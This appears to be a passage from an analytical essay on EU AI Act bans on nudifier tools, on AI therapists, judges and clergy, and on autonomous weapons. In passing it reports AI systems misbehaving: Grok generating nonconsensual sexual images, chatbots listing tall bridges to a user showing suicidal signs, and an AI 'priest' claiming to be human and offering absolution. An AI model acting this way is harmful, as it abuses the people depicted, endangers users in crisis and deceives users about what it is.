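The newest ban in Article 5 covers "nudifiers", AI tools that turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude one. An authority enforcing this ban does not have to prove that anyone suffered significant harm, although it does under the ban on manipulation. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes how easy the tools are to use. A user signs up with an email address, uploads a portrait and gets the first few pictures free, and the person in the portrait does not have to agree or even know.

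### From Grok to a new ban

Nudifier apps had spread for years and caused repeated scandals, but the greatest public outcry was over Grok, a general chatbot available on the social network X. In early 2026, people used Grok to make a very large number of sexualised images of others without their consent, including images of children.

The EU was already negotiating a law to which it could add a ban. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban on nudifiers, and Spain proposed one to the other member states. The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 and published the final law on 24 July. Companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems. The process took just over a year from the Commission's draft to application,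 compared with almost four years for the first eight bans.

### When consent counts

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5(1), and the Commission counts them as one practice. Point (ba) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

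Consent lifts the ban on intimate images of adults if it is free, informed and specific to the image. In Feinberg's terms, a woman may waive her right for a particular picture, but she cannot relinquish it by accepting general terms of service. Someone who makes such an image without her consent wrongs her by taking control of how she appears sexually. The dignity at stake is therefore dignity as empowerment, as with the fitness app that exploited Maria's loneliness. The objection is also principle-based, because a more convincing picture makes the wrong worse.

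A company that sells nudifiers cannot know which customers will keep their pictures private, and a realistic picture can be copied, stolen or sent in anger years later. That is a good reason to stop the company, even for someone who doubts that every private picture is a serious wrong. It is less obvious that a picture wrongs anyone if its maker never shows it to anyone, because people are free to imagine whatever they like about a colleague.

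Consent never lifts the ban on child sexual abuse material. Children cannot validly agree to such images, and no parent can agree for them, so their right is inalienable in McConnell's strict sense. The only exception is where national law recognises a right to handle the material, as it may for police investigating a case or testers checking whether a system can produce it.

The ban also covers wholly synthetic material that shows no real child, so inalienable rights do not fully explain it. The law's preamble adds that such systems risk normalising and perpetuating sexual violence against children. This is a claim about consequences, and the preamble cites no evidence for it. Pinker's demand for evidence applies here, but little evidence is needed to justify the ban, because the practice has hardly any legitimate uses and the law exempts those. Allowing synthetic material would also force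 investigators to work out whether each child in a picture was real.

### Who has to do what

Both points sound categorical, but a further paragraph, 1a, narrows them. Recital 12 in the preamble explains the result, which amounts to three rules:

1. A provider may not supply a system intended to produce the prohibited material.
2. A provider may not supply any other system if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using it and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.
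3. A deployer may not use any system for the purpose of making such material.

A website that offers to undress anyone in a photograph breaks the rule on intended purpose. A site may still specialise in nude images of consenting adults, but it needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The most popular nudifiers do not seem to have one. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that these sites mainly rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings, which ask users to confirm that they have consent but do not verify it.

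The rule on other systems applies to general image generators and chatbots such as Grok. An authority must ask whether the provider could have foreseen the prohibited images and whether users can produce them repeatedly without significant technical changes to the system. If so, it must examine the safeguards. The recital's examples include removing harmful pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering users' requests and the resulting images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited images or make them sufficiently unlikely. If users bypass them, the provider must respond.

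Deployers have a lighter burden. A design studio may use a badly protected tool for lawful work and does not break the ban if the tool produces a nude image by accident, but it does if it deliberately tricks a well-protected tool into making one. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A boy who uses a site at home to undress a classmate in a photograph therefore does not violate Article 5, though the site probably does, and his conduct has to be dealt with under criminal law.

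The recital also excludes images of cartoons, physically impossible bodies and people nobody could identify. Brightening an existing nude photograph is not manipulation in the legal sense, because it does not expose more of the person. An app for trying on clothes is lawful if it reveals no intimate parts. Doctors may use AI to produce a nude depiction of an unconscious patient if they need it for diagnosis or treatment.

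### Risk management inside a prohibition

The rule for general systems requires providers to anticipate misuse, reduce it, watch for failures and correct them. These are the steps of risk management, although the rule appears in a list of prohibited practices.

If people try to undress someone with a general image tool 1 million times a year and its safeguards stop 99.9% of the attempts, the tool still produces 1,000 abusive pictures. If no safeguard on the market works better and the company corrects the failures it learns about, the company may well be complying with Article 5. If its competitors later learn to stop 99.99% of attempts, the tool may become illegal without having changed. Under a categorical ban, each of the 1,000 pictures would have been a violation from the start.

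Banning every system able to produce such images would probably have outlawed most image generators, because a model that can draw a nude for an anatomy book and put an actor's face on a stunt double has the abilities it needs to undress a stranger. The recital therefore says that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. The ban restricts what providers supply and what deployers do with it.

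If legislators had punished only the people who make the images, companies would have had less reason to install safeguards, and each victim would have depended on the police finding an offender who may be anonymous.

A more serious alternative is what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule, under which the provider would pay compensation for every abusive picture, however good its safeguards were. No authority would have to decide which safeguards were adequate, and companies would have a reason to do better than the state of the art. However, a wealthy company could treat the payments as a cost of doing business, much as the parents in Haifa may have treated the fine for collecting their children late. Compensation would work better alongside the safeguards than in place of them.

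Models that anyone can download are the hardest case, because users can run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards. Köver explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model becomes responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. This is fair to the original developer, but it helps little if whoever modified the model is anonymous. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that at least two nudifier sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

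### Why this ban needs a defence

In recital 14 the legislature admits that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argues that they are proportionate because they protect other people's rights, including dignity and privacy. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and only systems that make a picture more revealing or explicit. Providers of general systems have to take only reasonable measures. The legislature also states that the bans respect the essence of both freedoms.

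Proportionality matters even for a ban on what the same preamble calls sexual violence, because the ban also burdens people who have abused nobody, such as film studios and software developers. The recital does not weigh a woman's dignity against the amusement of someone who undresses her picture. Doing so would repeat the mistake Radin found in economists who counted a rape as a benefit to the rapist. The EU court also checked that the ban on the Bonn laser game was proportionate, even though it accepted dignity as the reason for that ban.

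The defence therefore depends on the safeguards rule. If Article 5 banned every general tool that had ever produced an abusive picture, the claim that the law requires only reasonable measures would be false.

A full defence must also show that milder measures would not work, and recital 14 does not discuss any. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap by pointing out that existing EU rules take effect only after the harm is done, rely on victims to find and report the images, and place their heaviest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the images are on small sites, often based abroad. The rules also set no fixed deadline for removing images, while American and British rules require removal within 48 hours. A deadline would be milder than a ban and worth having as well, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded,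 so the case for prevention rests partly on the harm being irreversible.

Shultz and colleagues also searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members who were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that linked their biographies or portraits directly to a nudifier. In many other cases the researchers found only a search result, which may have pointed to an image that no longer existed or never had. The audit is therefore better evidence of whom this trade targets than of how many people it has depicted.

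### Objections to the new ban

EDRi and its allies accept that the harm is severe but fear that the ban will restrict consensual adult expression, sex workers and information about sexual health. The law partly meets this objection by exempting images made with consent and images that reveal no intimate parts. The greater worry is that companies will block too much, because blocking too little can bring a fine of €35 million or more, while blocking too much only annoys some customers. Checking that everyone in a picture has consented is also expensive, so most general tools will probably refuse all requests for realistic nude images. Adults who want such images of themselves will then need a specialised service, which is a real loss but a small one compared with the harm the ban prevents.

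EDRi and its allies also argue that the law focuses on identifiability and body parts when the real issue is consent. Identifiability is a sensible requirement, because if nobody can be identified, there is usually nobody whose consent is missing. The complaint about body parts is stronger. In January 2026 Reuters reported that users were asking Grok to put women from ordinary photographs into bikinis. A realistic picture like this can humiliate the woman it shows, but the ban doesn't cover it unless it reveals her intimate parts or shows sexually explicit activity. Legislators chose a rule that authorities can apply without judging how sexual a picture is, but it excludes some of the abuse that prompted the law.

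Another objection is that companies may have to answer for what other people do with their products. EDRi and its allies say a provider should not be liable just because someone can trick or adapt a general-purpose system. Under the final text, a successful trick counts as a violation only if the provider's safeguards were inadequate. But the provider has to take foreseeable tricks into account, and tricks are easy to foresee. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of people, but users can get round the blocks. How much failure is allowed will depend on how authorities interpret "adequate". The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans only on the day the bans began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

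The procedure is also controversial because legislators added the new bans to a law meant to simplify the AI Act, instead of using the yearly review of prohibited practices under Article 112. EDRi and its allies say that this bypassed proper consultation, especially with the affected communities. They also say that legislators recognized harms selectively, acting on a scandal that attracted attention but leaving other gaps open, such as emotion recognition in policing and migration.

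The procedural complaint is only partly convincing. Adding a ban takes an ordinary law in any case, and the Parliament and the Council passed one. The slower route might also have produced no ban, since most of the member states consulted for the Commission's review in May saw no need to change the list. But a proper consultation could have tested the definitions before they became law, starting with the line drawn at intimate parts. The charge of selectivity is harder to answer. It doesn't justify allowing nudifiers, but it is a good reason to look at the other gaps with the same urgency.

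Some governments also had doubts, mostly about timing and drafting. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their views from February. Finland did not support adding prohibitions that might delay the rest of the law, because companies needed to know before August whether the high-risk duties would be postponed. Belgium supported the aim but also wanted no delay. Ireland asked for careful drafting, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. The EU narrowly avoided the feared delay by publishing the law nine days before the original deadline. Duplication remains possible, because the same act may violate both Article 5 and criminal law. In the preamble, the EU tells member states to respect the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offence.

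### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce most of Article 5, and their readiness varies. Germany gave the task to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the Act, according to Köver. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI Office only five months before the new ban began to apply. Austria had not named an authority by 2 December, according to a press release from the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026).

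The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. The Commission is also responsible for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform. A new case about Grok on X would therefore go to the Commission. The non-profit Future of Life Institute commented on the Commission's draft procedural rules for such cases in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

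The European Commission's announcement of 2 December, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026), mentions no investigation or fine under Article 5. It reports requests for information to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta about how they prevent the spread of nudifiers. The requests were made under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and are not accusations that the companies broke the law. Using that law makes sense because an app store or search engine can give people access to a nudifier without being its provider or deployer.

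On the same day, Mantzarlis and Shultz could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. They also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who did not exist, to avoid abusing a real one. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude version for free.

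This is strong evidence of weak safeguards but not proof that the sites broke the law, because the ban on intimate images protects only identifiable people. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators should either see how the sites process photographs or test the sites with real pictures that people have donated for the purpose. One day is also too short to judge whether a ban works.

Low fines may be a longer-lasting problem. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A nudifier site with an annual turnover of €2 million would therefore pay at most €140,000, which it might earn back in a month. An order to withdraw the system from the market would hurt it more. Victims may also go to court without waiting for an authority to act, but they first have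 to find out who runs the site.

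## Therapists, judges and clergy: work people want kept human

Most practices banned by Article 5 of the AI Act would be wrong even if a person carried them out. For example, an artist who paints a realistic nude of a colleague without her consent wrongs her. Therapy, judging and pastoral care are valuable work, and critics object only to handing them over to a machine. Article 5 does not ban handing them over, and anyone who wants a ban has to explain what people would lose if a machine did the work well.

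### Weizenbaum's objection

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist's first interview with a patient. He meant it as an experiment with language. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that he was astounded when others hailed it as the beginning of cheap electronic psychotherapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that there are some tasks people should not give to computers, even if computers can do them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask this about a judge or a psychiatrist.

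Weizenbaum wrote in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that he saw no way to set an upper limit on computers' intelligence. But a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* adds that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Just Tech's summary of the book, which has the same title, highlights his distinction between deciding, which a program can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes judgement.

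Weizenbaum also feared that patients treated by a program might come to see themselves as objects, much as he thought surgeons can come to see people after years of cutting and sewing. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy saw no good objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum pointed out that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders but harms the patient in other ways.

Some of these reasons could stop applying. The appeal to wisdom rests on how well computers currently perform, as the word "now" shows. The fear about patients' self-image is a prediction, which researchers could test by questioning patients before and after treatment. The claim that a computer's intelligence is alien would last longer, but it doesn't justify a ban on its own. A therapist from a distant country may also find a patient's concerns foreign, and we don't forbid her to practise. Weizenbaum has to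 show that patients and defendants are owed a therapist or judge who shares a human life with them, as well as that sharing one helps in doing the job.

### What people say in surveys

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School (2025) asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, support for automation rose from 30% of occupations in the first rating to 58% in the second. Much of the initial resistance was therefore about performance. The researchers also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. A small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers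 and therapists, stayed off limits however good the AI was.

It is hard to know how much of the remaining resistance was based on principle. Someone who thinks human company is part of what a therapist provides may be unable to imagine a machine doing the job better. That person may reject the AI because they do not believe it would be as good as described, and might change their mind after meeting one that was.

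*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers four uses of AI in two studies, found that most participants did not oppose using AI. Most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial, as someone objecting on principle would. But this is easy to say in a questionnaire, and people who say they will never change their minds often do when the benefit is in front of them.

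People's explanations suggest that principles matter most for the least popular uses. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people about ten possible uses, five of them in professions. The averages they report imply that about 83% of those asked wanted someone to develop an AI IT-support specialist, 52% an AI lawyer and 38% an AI primary school teacher. About 30% of the explanations about the teacher and 22% of those about the lawyer appealed to a rule, such as "human interaction is better". These were the highest shares for any use, though still minorities.

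In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 American adults about 100 uses of AI. Each participant rated the acceptability of 12 uses and marked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. These five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability across uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70%, which suggests that people care about more than consequences. Part of the correlation may arise because people who dislike a use tick every bad quality. When the researchers gave supporters' and opponents' views of each use equal weight, the five qualities predicted 47% of the variation.

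Participants with more experience of AI also found its uses somewhat more acceptable. Familiarity may reduce objections, or people who object may avoid AI. If familiarity is the cause, a ban based on today's surveys would preserve an opinion that might otherwise have changed.

Surveys that offer more options than yes or no get more moderate answers. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 Americans who had used AI, asking them about 45 tasks. Participants were less willing to automate mental health tasks than travel or communication. When they answered in their own words, many wanted AI to do much of a task while a person kept oversight or the final say, which shows more support for human review than for a ban.

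People's objections in a survey may also not match their behavior. In early 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, and about 13% said they had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those who had, more than 90% found it helpful. They are probably not the same people who told Friis and Riley that AI therapy was repugnant, so a ban would take something away from one group because another group finds it wrong.

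### Is repugnance a reason?

The economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant when some people want to take part in it and others want to stop them. Examples in his paper "Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets" (2007) include selling horse meat for human consumption, which Californians voted to ban in 1998 but French butchers still do. Repugnance also changes over time. Much of medieval Europe condemned lending at interest, which is now ordinary, and indentured servitude used to be common but is now illegal.

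Roth treats repugnance as a constraint on market design, much like a technical limit. He does not claim that it is usually right, and he has helped to work around it, for example by designing exchanges in which patients swap willing kidney donors without payment. On this view, a company can use the surveys to predict where it will meet resistance, but a legislature cannot use them to determine whether that resistance is justified.

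The bioethicist Leon Kass made a stronger claim in "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay against human cloning. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, but thought that in crucial cases it expresses a "deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples include incest and eating human flesh. Most of us are more certain that these are wrong than of any theory about why, and losing a debate would not change our minds.

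But people have felt just as certain that harmless things were wrong. In Gallup polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Kass himself opposed in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s, before it became a routine way to have children. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that majorities have repeatedly used disgust to keep down groups such as Jews and gay people. People often can't tell whether their own strong feelings come from wisdom or prejudice.

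Unlike these prejudices, repugnance at AI therapists is not aimed at a group of people, but a mistaken ban could still hurt patients who have no other help. It is sensible to treat repugnance as a prompt to look for a reason, and to give up the ban if nobody finds one. Weizenbaum seems to have seen this limit. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Computer Power and Human Reason Quotes*, he accepts that his judgements about what is "morally repugnant" have moral force only on himself.

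### The case for AI judges

Many courts serve people badly. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. He also mentions a study of American asylum cases assigned at random to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an algorithm would remove such differences, because it would give the same answer to the same case on any day.

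Eugene Volokh sees no reason in principle to bar an AI from replacing human judges if a panel of expert lawyers finds its written judgments at least as persuasive as theirs. Richard Susskind, who writes on the future of courts, also thinks we should compare results rather than worry about whether a machine reasons as a judge does.

No AI had come close to passing Volokh's test when Tasioulas wrote, but the technology has since improved a great deal. In 2026 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a problem about which state's law applied to a car accident, which 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 followed the law every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. This was a narrow question with a fairly clear legal answer, so the result does not show that GPT-5 could run a murder trial. Sunstein's point about consistency is also weaker for language models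 than for older software, because language models can answer differently when someone rewords the same facts. Still, opponents of AI judges can no longer rely on the argument that AI is bad at law.

### Why it might matter who decides

Tasioulas focuses on what a good judge does besides reaching the right result. In his view, the rule of law respects people's ability to act on reasons by letting them find out what the law is, plan around it and expect officials to apply it. He thinks an AI judge would fall short in three ways.

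- Explainability: the losing side should hear the reasons that actually produced the decision. One image program learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. A court program might similarly rely on which law firms were involved, while a second program wrote a legal justification that had no influence on the outcome.
- Answerability: a human judge can commit herself to the law and stand behind a particular decision. The people who design an AI system can answer for the system in general, but none of them decided this case.
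- Reciprocity: a judge and a citizen are both guided by the same law and can each recognise the other as someone who acts on reasons. A trial gives them a chance to exchange those reasons.

English and American jurors normally give no reasons for their verdicts, and nobody can later demand that they defend them, yet few people think a jury trial wrongs the defendant. Explanations and answerability therefore can't be essential to every legitimate verdict, although a jury works under a judge who does give reasons. Juries don't weaken the argument from reciprocity, because jurors are fellow citizens who live under the law they apply.

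Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that when a court sends a man to prison for life, someone should understand what that means for him and take responsibility for doing it. This is missing when an AI makes the decision, even if the decision is right and well explained. Susienka says the man is owed recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to anyone as a moral agent. An official who reads out a program's conclusion has not shown him that respect. She adds that officials and citizens who hand over such decisions also harm their own dignity, because they stop asking whether the law and its punishments are right.

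Her argument is weaker where she objects that an AI judges people by statistics about others, since Schauer showed that human judges also generalise. The argument also assumes an attentive judge, but one who sentences forty people in a morning may not feel the weight of those decisions at all. Tasioulas replies to this kind of criticism that human judges at least might live up to the ideal, but that possibility does little for someone whose judge did not.

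The main claim still meets the requirement for a dignity argument for a ban, because it identifies a form of treatment that is the same whether the sentence is right or wrong, namely being punished when no person has considered your side. It also fits Waldron's account of dignity as a rank that includes the standing to be heard.

That doesn't settle how much it should count against accuracy. Suppose human judges wrongly refuse 100 out of every 1,000 refugees with good claims, and an AI would wrongly refuse 50. Keeping human judges would then deny protection from persecution to 50 more people in every 1,000, and it would be hard to justify this to them by saying that they had received recognition. Tasioulas accepts that his argument is not a complete case against AI courts and that the answer may vary from one kind of case to another. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon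 and colleagues (2026) want a "non-delegable core" of state decisions for which someone must remain accountable, however good the algorithms become. They also accept that a government fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would clearly improve people's lives.

### A ban, a choice or a review?

One compromise is to require human review, with a judge reading and signing decisions that an AI drafts. Susienka doubts that this is enough, because reviewers are under pressure to agree with the draft. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that people in this position can become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control. The workload matters as much as the wording of the duty, since a judge who has to review 160 drafts in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each.

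Susienka prefers a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would let the public work out which ones. She would not necessarily stop people from choosing an AI judge. Someone from a group that human judges have long treated unfairly may have good reason to want one.

In a criminal court, that choice would be dangerous. A defendant in jail who could have an AI hearing tomorrow or a human one in three months would often take the AI, whatever he thought of it. Prosecutors could also offer a lighter sentence to anyone who gave up the right to a human judge. The cheap tickets on Satz's *Titanic* raise the same problem. The right to a human judge should therefore be inalienable when the state may imprison someone, deport a refugee or take away a child. In practice, this means banning AI from making the final decision in these cases.

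Such a ban would still let a judge consult an AI. The judge could reach a provisional view first, then read the AI's draft and give reasons for any disagreement. This should recover some of the accuracy lost to the ban, if the judge has time to do it properly. If judges kept overruling drafts that turned out to be right, and many refugees died as a result, the ban on AI asylum decisions would become very hard to defend.

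For small civil claims, it is enough to let an AI decide first and give either side the right to appeal to a human judge, who would consider the case afresh. A tenant who wants a €400 deposit back has much more to lose from a two-year case than from letting an AI decide. If either side could insist on a human judge from the start, a landlord who was wrongly keeping the deposit would do so just to cause delay. Private arbitration can go further where both sides agree in advance. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing its decisions.

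EU law already contains parts of this scheme. Data protection law generally gives people the right not to have important decisions about them made solely by a machine. One exception is explicit consent, but someone who has consented can still ask for a person to intervene. The AI Act treats systems that help judges apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble says the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". But a preamble cannot itself ban anything, and Article 5 does not mention judges.

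### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois went further for therapists in August 2025, when it adopted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Under the act, only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public. A therapist may use AI for administrative work and, if the client agrees in writing, to record or transcribe sessions. The therapist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The ban on detecting emotions is stricter than Article 5, which makes an exception for medical purposes.

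The law's stated aim is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. The head of the state's licensing department said that people deserved care from real professionals, and that programs drawing on all corners of the internet could give harmful answers. These reasons are almost entirely about performance. A human therapist can qualify by passing exams and practising under supervision, but the law gives a program no way to qualify, however well it performs in trials.

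The evidence from 2025 was mixed. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the rest waited. Depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by 31% among those with anxiety. Both improvements were larger than in the waiting group. Users also rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. These results count a little against Weizenbaum's prediction, although a patient can like a program and still end up with a poorer view of himself.

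The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and staff watched the conversations so they could step in. Chatbots without such supervision did worse. Jared Moore and colleagues presented several models and commercial therapy bots with symptoms such as delusions and suicidal thoughts. The models responded inappropriately about a fifth of the time. In one test, a user who had just lost their job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and some of the programs listed them. Both studies used old models, so neither reliably shows how the best systems of late 2026 would perform.

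The Illinois law also covers the wrong products. It would ban a therapy program that a company had tested carefully and advertised honestly, but it might allow an untested chatbot that people confide in. This is because it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and probably also general chatbots that make no such claim. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

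Radin's double bind also applies to therapy. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classes as short of mental health professionals. For many of them, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all, and a ban would not increase the number of therapists.

A conditional ban would fit the state's reasons better. Companies could not sell a chatbot as therapy for a condition until trials had shown that it was safe and effective for that condition. Requiring human review would still make sense for patients at risk of suicide or psychosis, because one bad answer can be fatal and a supervisor can watch for particular signs. Similar safety duties should cover general chatbots that people can be expected to use in a crisis, whatever the company calls them.

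Susienka's argument about bearing the weight of a decision applies less strongly to therapy apps than to courts, because nobody is using power over an adult who opens an app. The argument is stronger when an insurer or a hospital replaces a therapist with a program, since the patient then loses someone who had a duty of care. Patients in that situation should have a right to a human therapist without paying more or waiting much longer, much as EFF wanted people to be able to refuse a faceprint without penalty.

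### Childcare and clergy

Small children cannot choose between a human carer and a machine, and a mistake in their upbringing may not show for years. It is therefore reasonable to require a responsible adult in every nursery, even if AI tells stories or watches for accidents. A staffing rule can do this without banning the technology.

Religious communities can keep their clergy human without help from the law. In April 2024 the American organisation Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", an animated AI character that told some users it was a real priest and offered them absolution. Catholics complained, and within days the organisation had removed the character's clerical collar and title. A government that banned AI clergy would have to decide who can perform a valid sacrament, a question most democracies leave to believers.

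## Weapons that choose their own targets

The question of who should decide matters even more for weapons than for courts, because a refugee can appeal against an AI judge's mistake but a mistaken killing cannot be reversed. The AI Act exempts purely military systems, so limits on autonomous weapons have to come from international law, individual governments or the companies that supply the technology.

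### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. UN guidance cited by Jurist similarly defines these weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

A remote-controlled drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot, who may be thousands of kilometres away, watches the target through a camera and decides whether to fire. Software that only suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon either, because an officer still has to approve the attack.

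But the officer's approval may mean very little. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. If the report is right, the officers often spent less time on each person than a judge who has to review 160 AI drafts in a day can spend on each draft.

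Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Many warships have guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a human crew would react too slowly. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. Few people object to a gun that shoots at missiles, and most arguments for a ban concern weapons that attack people.

### The dignity argument

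The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to hand over the decision to kill to an automated process, however well the process works. A year later Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have the power of life and death over people. In later work he added that a person whom an algorithm has selected for death cannot hope for mercy. Their argument has four steps:

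1. Killing a person wrongs them unless someone who can grasp what it means to end a life has decided that this person may be killed.
2. A machine can compare a person with a description of a target, but it cannot grasp what it is doing.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human being makes the decision about that person.
4. The killing therefore wrongs the victim, even if the victim is an enemy soldier, the weapon hits nobody else and the law allows the attack.

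In a related argument from 2016, the philosopher Robert Sparrow held that even enemies in war owe each other minimal respect, which requires the attacker to relate to the target as a person. He conceded that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as it does in the treatment of corpses.

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer think the main advantage of the dignity objection is that it rests on principle. In 2019 they advised campaigners to put dignity first, because better engineering would not affect that argument. Campaigners had often said that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which may one day stop being true.

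The argument is also about how people are treated, not just a feeling of disgust, so it meets the minimum requirement for an appeal to dignity. Its first and third steps are still open to doubt.

### Landmines, artillery and bombs

Soldiers often kill people without deciding anything about them individually. An artillery crew may shell a wood 20 kilometres away without knowing who is in it, and a landmine may kill someone years after the person who laid it has died. If killing people this way wrongs them, most deaths in modern war involve that wrong, and a ban on autonomous weapons would prevent very little of it.

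Supporters of the argument could condemn shelling too, but few do. A better reply is that the artillery officer has judged a particular attack. She has reason to believe that enemy soldiers are in the wood now, and she can be expected to think about who else might be there. Someone who releases a drone to search a city for a week cannot make that judgement, because he doesn't know where, when or whom it will strike.

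The reply is sound, but it narrows the argument. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to attack tanks in an empty stretch of desert for the next ten minutes. She understands what she is doing about as well as the artillery officer does, so the third step is false in her case. The argument therefore counts against weapons that operate over large areas or long periods, but not against autonomy itself.

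Another reply is that shells do not select anyone, whereas an autonomous weapon that hunts people kills a person solely because he matches a profile. This objection resembles the one against predicting crime from personality, but war differs from policing. Soldiers are normally killed as members of a category, and a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy because of his uniform, without asking what he has done or hearing his side.

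Heyns's point about mercy remains. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, because the man looked too much like a fellow human being. The law allowed him to fire, and software that followed the law perfectly would probably have done so. But this kind of mercy depends on seeing the enemy, which an artillery crew cannot do, and many soldiers in Orwell's place would have fired. Losing it is a reason to regret the spread of autonomous weapons, but it is hard to call that loss a violation of anyone's rights.

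### Would civilians be safer?

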